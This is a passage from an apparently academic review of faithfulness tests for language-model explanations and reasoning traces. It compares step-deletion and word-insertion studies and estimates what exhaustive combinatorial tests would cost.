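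The findings of Chowdhury and Manocha still conflict with those of Basu and Chakraborty, and the definitions can't explain why. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on GSM8K by deleting reasoning steps while leaving the question visible. Chowdhury and Manocha found that greedy deletion cut the reasoning from 9.2 steps to 4.0 and kept the answer in 94% of cases. Basu and Chakraborty found that removing a single step changed the answer 91% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one step in a nine-step trace would be removable at the start, yet greedy deletion removed about five.

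The size of the steps probably doesn't explain the difference either. Basu and Chakraborty used sentences, but when Chowdhury and Manocha did the same, the removable share rose from 46% to 51%. Different prompts or failures to read the answers could explain it. Until someone repeats both tests with the same prompts and publishes the replies, neither figure reliably measures how much this model depends on its written steps.

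### Do these tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models write about themselves. They cite the sensitivity to small changes in wording described earlier, and add that a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Blanked-out text may look so unnatural that the model refuses to respond, and synthetic text may contain patterns that let the model pass the test without revealing its reasons. Many tests also assume that each part of the input contributes independently. They therefore want researchers to also judge explanations by whether they help people act, although they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

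Earlier work by Siegel and colleagues offers the best reply, although they did not present it as one. Their test extends the word-insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues. It compares how often explanations mention inserted words that changed the prediction with how often they mention inserted words that did not. A model gains nothing by repeating the entire question in every explanation, because it then mentions both kinds of words equally often.

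This makes sensitivity to wording part of the test. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged whether "An older man is outdoors" followed from a description of a man sweeping the ground near a building. Changing "the building" to "the greyish building" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 93.8%, but the explanation didn't mention the colour. A faithful explanation should have mentioned it, even though the reaction is odd.

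Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Larger and more capable models scored higher on all the study's measures. Random variation would make it harder to distinguish words that mattered from words that did not, but it would be unlikely to produce such a consistent trend. With these models, the test can also use label probabilities, which avoids the randomness of sampling an answer.

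Basu and Chakraborty found no such effect of size, but they measured something different. Siegel and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, which means that an explanation describes what influenced the answer, from causal faithfulness, which means that the answer depends on the written reasoning. An explanation written after the answer can have explanatory faithfulness but not causal faithfulness.

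The reply does not answer every objection. Random insertions rarely change a prediction, and an explanation can mention a word without saying that it mattered. The inserted words are also only a sample, so a good score doesn't prove that the explanation covers every influential word. Still, the criticism applies much more strongly to a single redaction than to a comparison across many changes. Removing several parts together, as the search for minimal cores does, also avoids the assumption that the parts contribute independently.

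### Which tests could be exact?

Several of these experiments are small enough to replace sampling with a check of every combination. If each part can only be present or absent, the number of prompts for one answer is:

| Parts | Typical number | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| documents given to Command R+ | 5 | 32 |
| steps in a lookup puzzle | 2 to 6 | 4 to 64 |
| sentences in GPT-5.4's reasoning about a film review | about 7 | 128 |
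| steps in the study of minimal cores | about 10 | 1,024 |
| words in a tweet | about 13 | 8,192 |

The cited documents are the easiest case for a real system. With 32 prompts, a program could find every set of documents that guarantees a given statement, no matter which other documents are missing. If the empty set is sufficient, the model can produce the statement without any of the documents. The main difficulty is deciding whether two differently worded answers make the same statement, so it would be best to start with questions that have short factual answers.

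Reasoning traces would benefit most from a full table of the model's answers, which for ten steps would cover all 1,024 combinations. The table would contain the true minimal core, including any core that greedy deletion misses. It would also show, without further runs, which steps meet the stronger condition of guaranteeing the answer whichever of the others are present. If the answer is the same in all 1,024 rows, the model does not need the written steps. If the answer stays the same when any one step is deleted but changes when certain steps are deleted together, those steps are redundant, but the answer still depends on them. Testing one step at a time cannot distinguish these two cases.

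An exact version of Basu and Chakraborty's test would take 128 runs for each of GPT-5.4's seven-sentence film reviews, instead of the 17 their method needs. They put the cost of their test at $1 to $2 per model and task, so the exact version would cost roughly $8 to $15. It would be a proof only if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. An open-weight model with fixed software and greedy decoding can meet this condition, but users of a commercial service usually can't verify it.

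The table would cover deleted steps but not false ones. False steps are simplest to include in lookup puzzles, because every possible result comes from a known list of names. If a puzzle had 20 names, proving that the second of two stated steps determines the answer would take 20 runs, one for each name that could appear in the first step. For a six-step puzzle, holding one step fixed and varying the other five would take 3.2 million runs.
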